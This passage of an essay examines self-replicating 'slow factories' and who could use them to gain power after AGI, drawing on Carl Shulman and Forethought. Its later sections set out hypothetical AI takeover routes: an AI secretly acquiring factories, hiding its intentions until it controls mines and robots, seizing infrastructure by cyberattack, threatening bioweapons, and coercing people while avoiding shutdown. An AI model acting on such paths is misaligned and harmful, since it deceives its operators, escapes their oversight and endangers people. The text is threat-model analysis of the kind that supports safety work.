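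The largest powers could instead agree to slow down. In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher says that fear of a rival's military dominance is the strongest pressure for rapid growth, so an agreement that reduced this fear could slow growth significantly. Large, visible factories would be easier to inspect than software. But a country that broke the agreement could double its production at least once before the others responded, and inspectors would also have to monitor what existing factories were making.

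Forethought argues that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Its rivals would have no single act to retaliate against. Forethought deliberately sets aside whether they would intervene by force, but this is one of the main uncertainties for slow factories. A commenter on Forethought's article thought even a small nation could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked or embargoed it.

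### States, companies and AI systems

A large state is in the best position to use slow factories to gain power over rivals. It already has land, mines, power stations and an army. It can issue its own permits, and it may have nuclear weapons to protect its growing industry. A small state could grow just as fast, but it would be easier to blockade or invade during the years when it was still weak.

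A government could tax or seize a company's factories, or forbid them to make weapons, long before the company outgrew it. The company could gain influence by becoming the government's main supplier of robots and weapons. If it secretly kept control of those machines, it might be able to betray the government and seize the state without needing to outproduce it.

An AI system acting against its operators would have even less to start with. Suppose it secretly obtained a 100-tonne factory like the one NASA's team designed, which draws 1.7 megawatts and might pass for an ordinary industrial site. After ten doublings, which would take ten years, the factories would have a mass of about 100,000 tonnes and draw 1,700 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. They would still be tiny compared with a national economy, and hiding them for that long seems close to impossible without help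 from people.

It would be easier for the system to hide its intentions. If people had already put AI in charge of mines, factories and robots because it was profitable, the system could behave well until it controlled enough of them. People would have supplied the land, permits and protection. Slow factories would then matter a great deal, and being able to see them would do little to protect people, because everyone would believe the factories were serving their owners.

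An AI system might also have faster ways to gain power. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman describes how it could use cyberattacks to take over infrastructure, threaten people with biological weapons, or offer technology to countries that cooperated with it. None of these requires it to outproduce humanity first, and the abilities they do require can't be inferred from a factory's doubling time.

Such a system would still need industry afterward. It would depend on people to replace failed chips and repair power stations until robots could do the work. If it destroyed human society before then, it would probably cause its own shutdown. It would therefore have to keep people working, by persuasion or force, while it built an industry that could run without them. With ordinary machines, this could take years, during which people could refuse to work, sabotage the machines or cut off their power.
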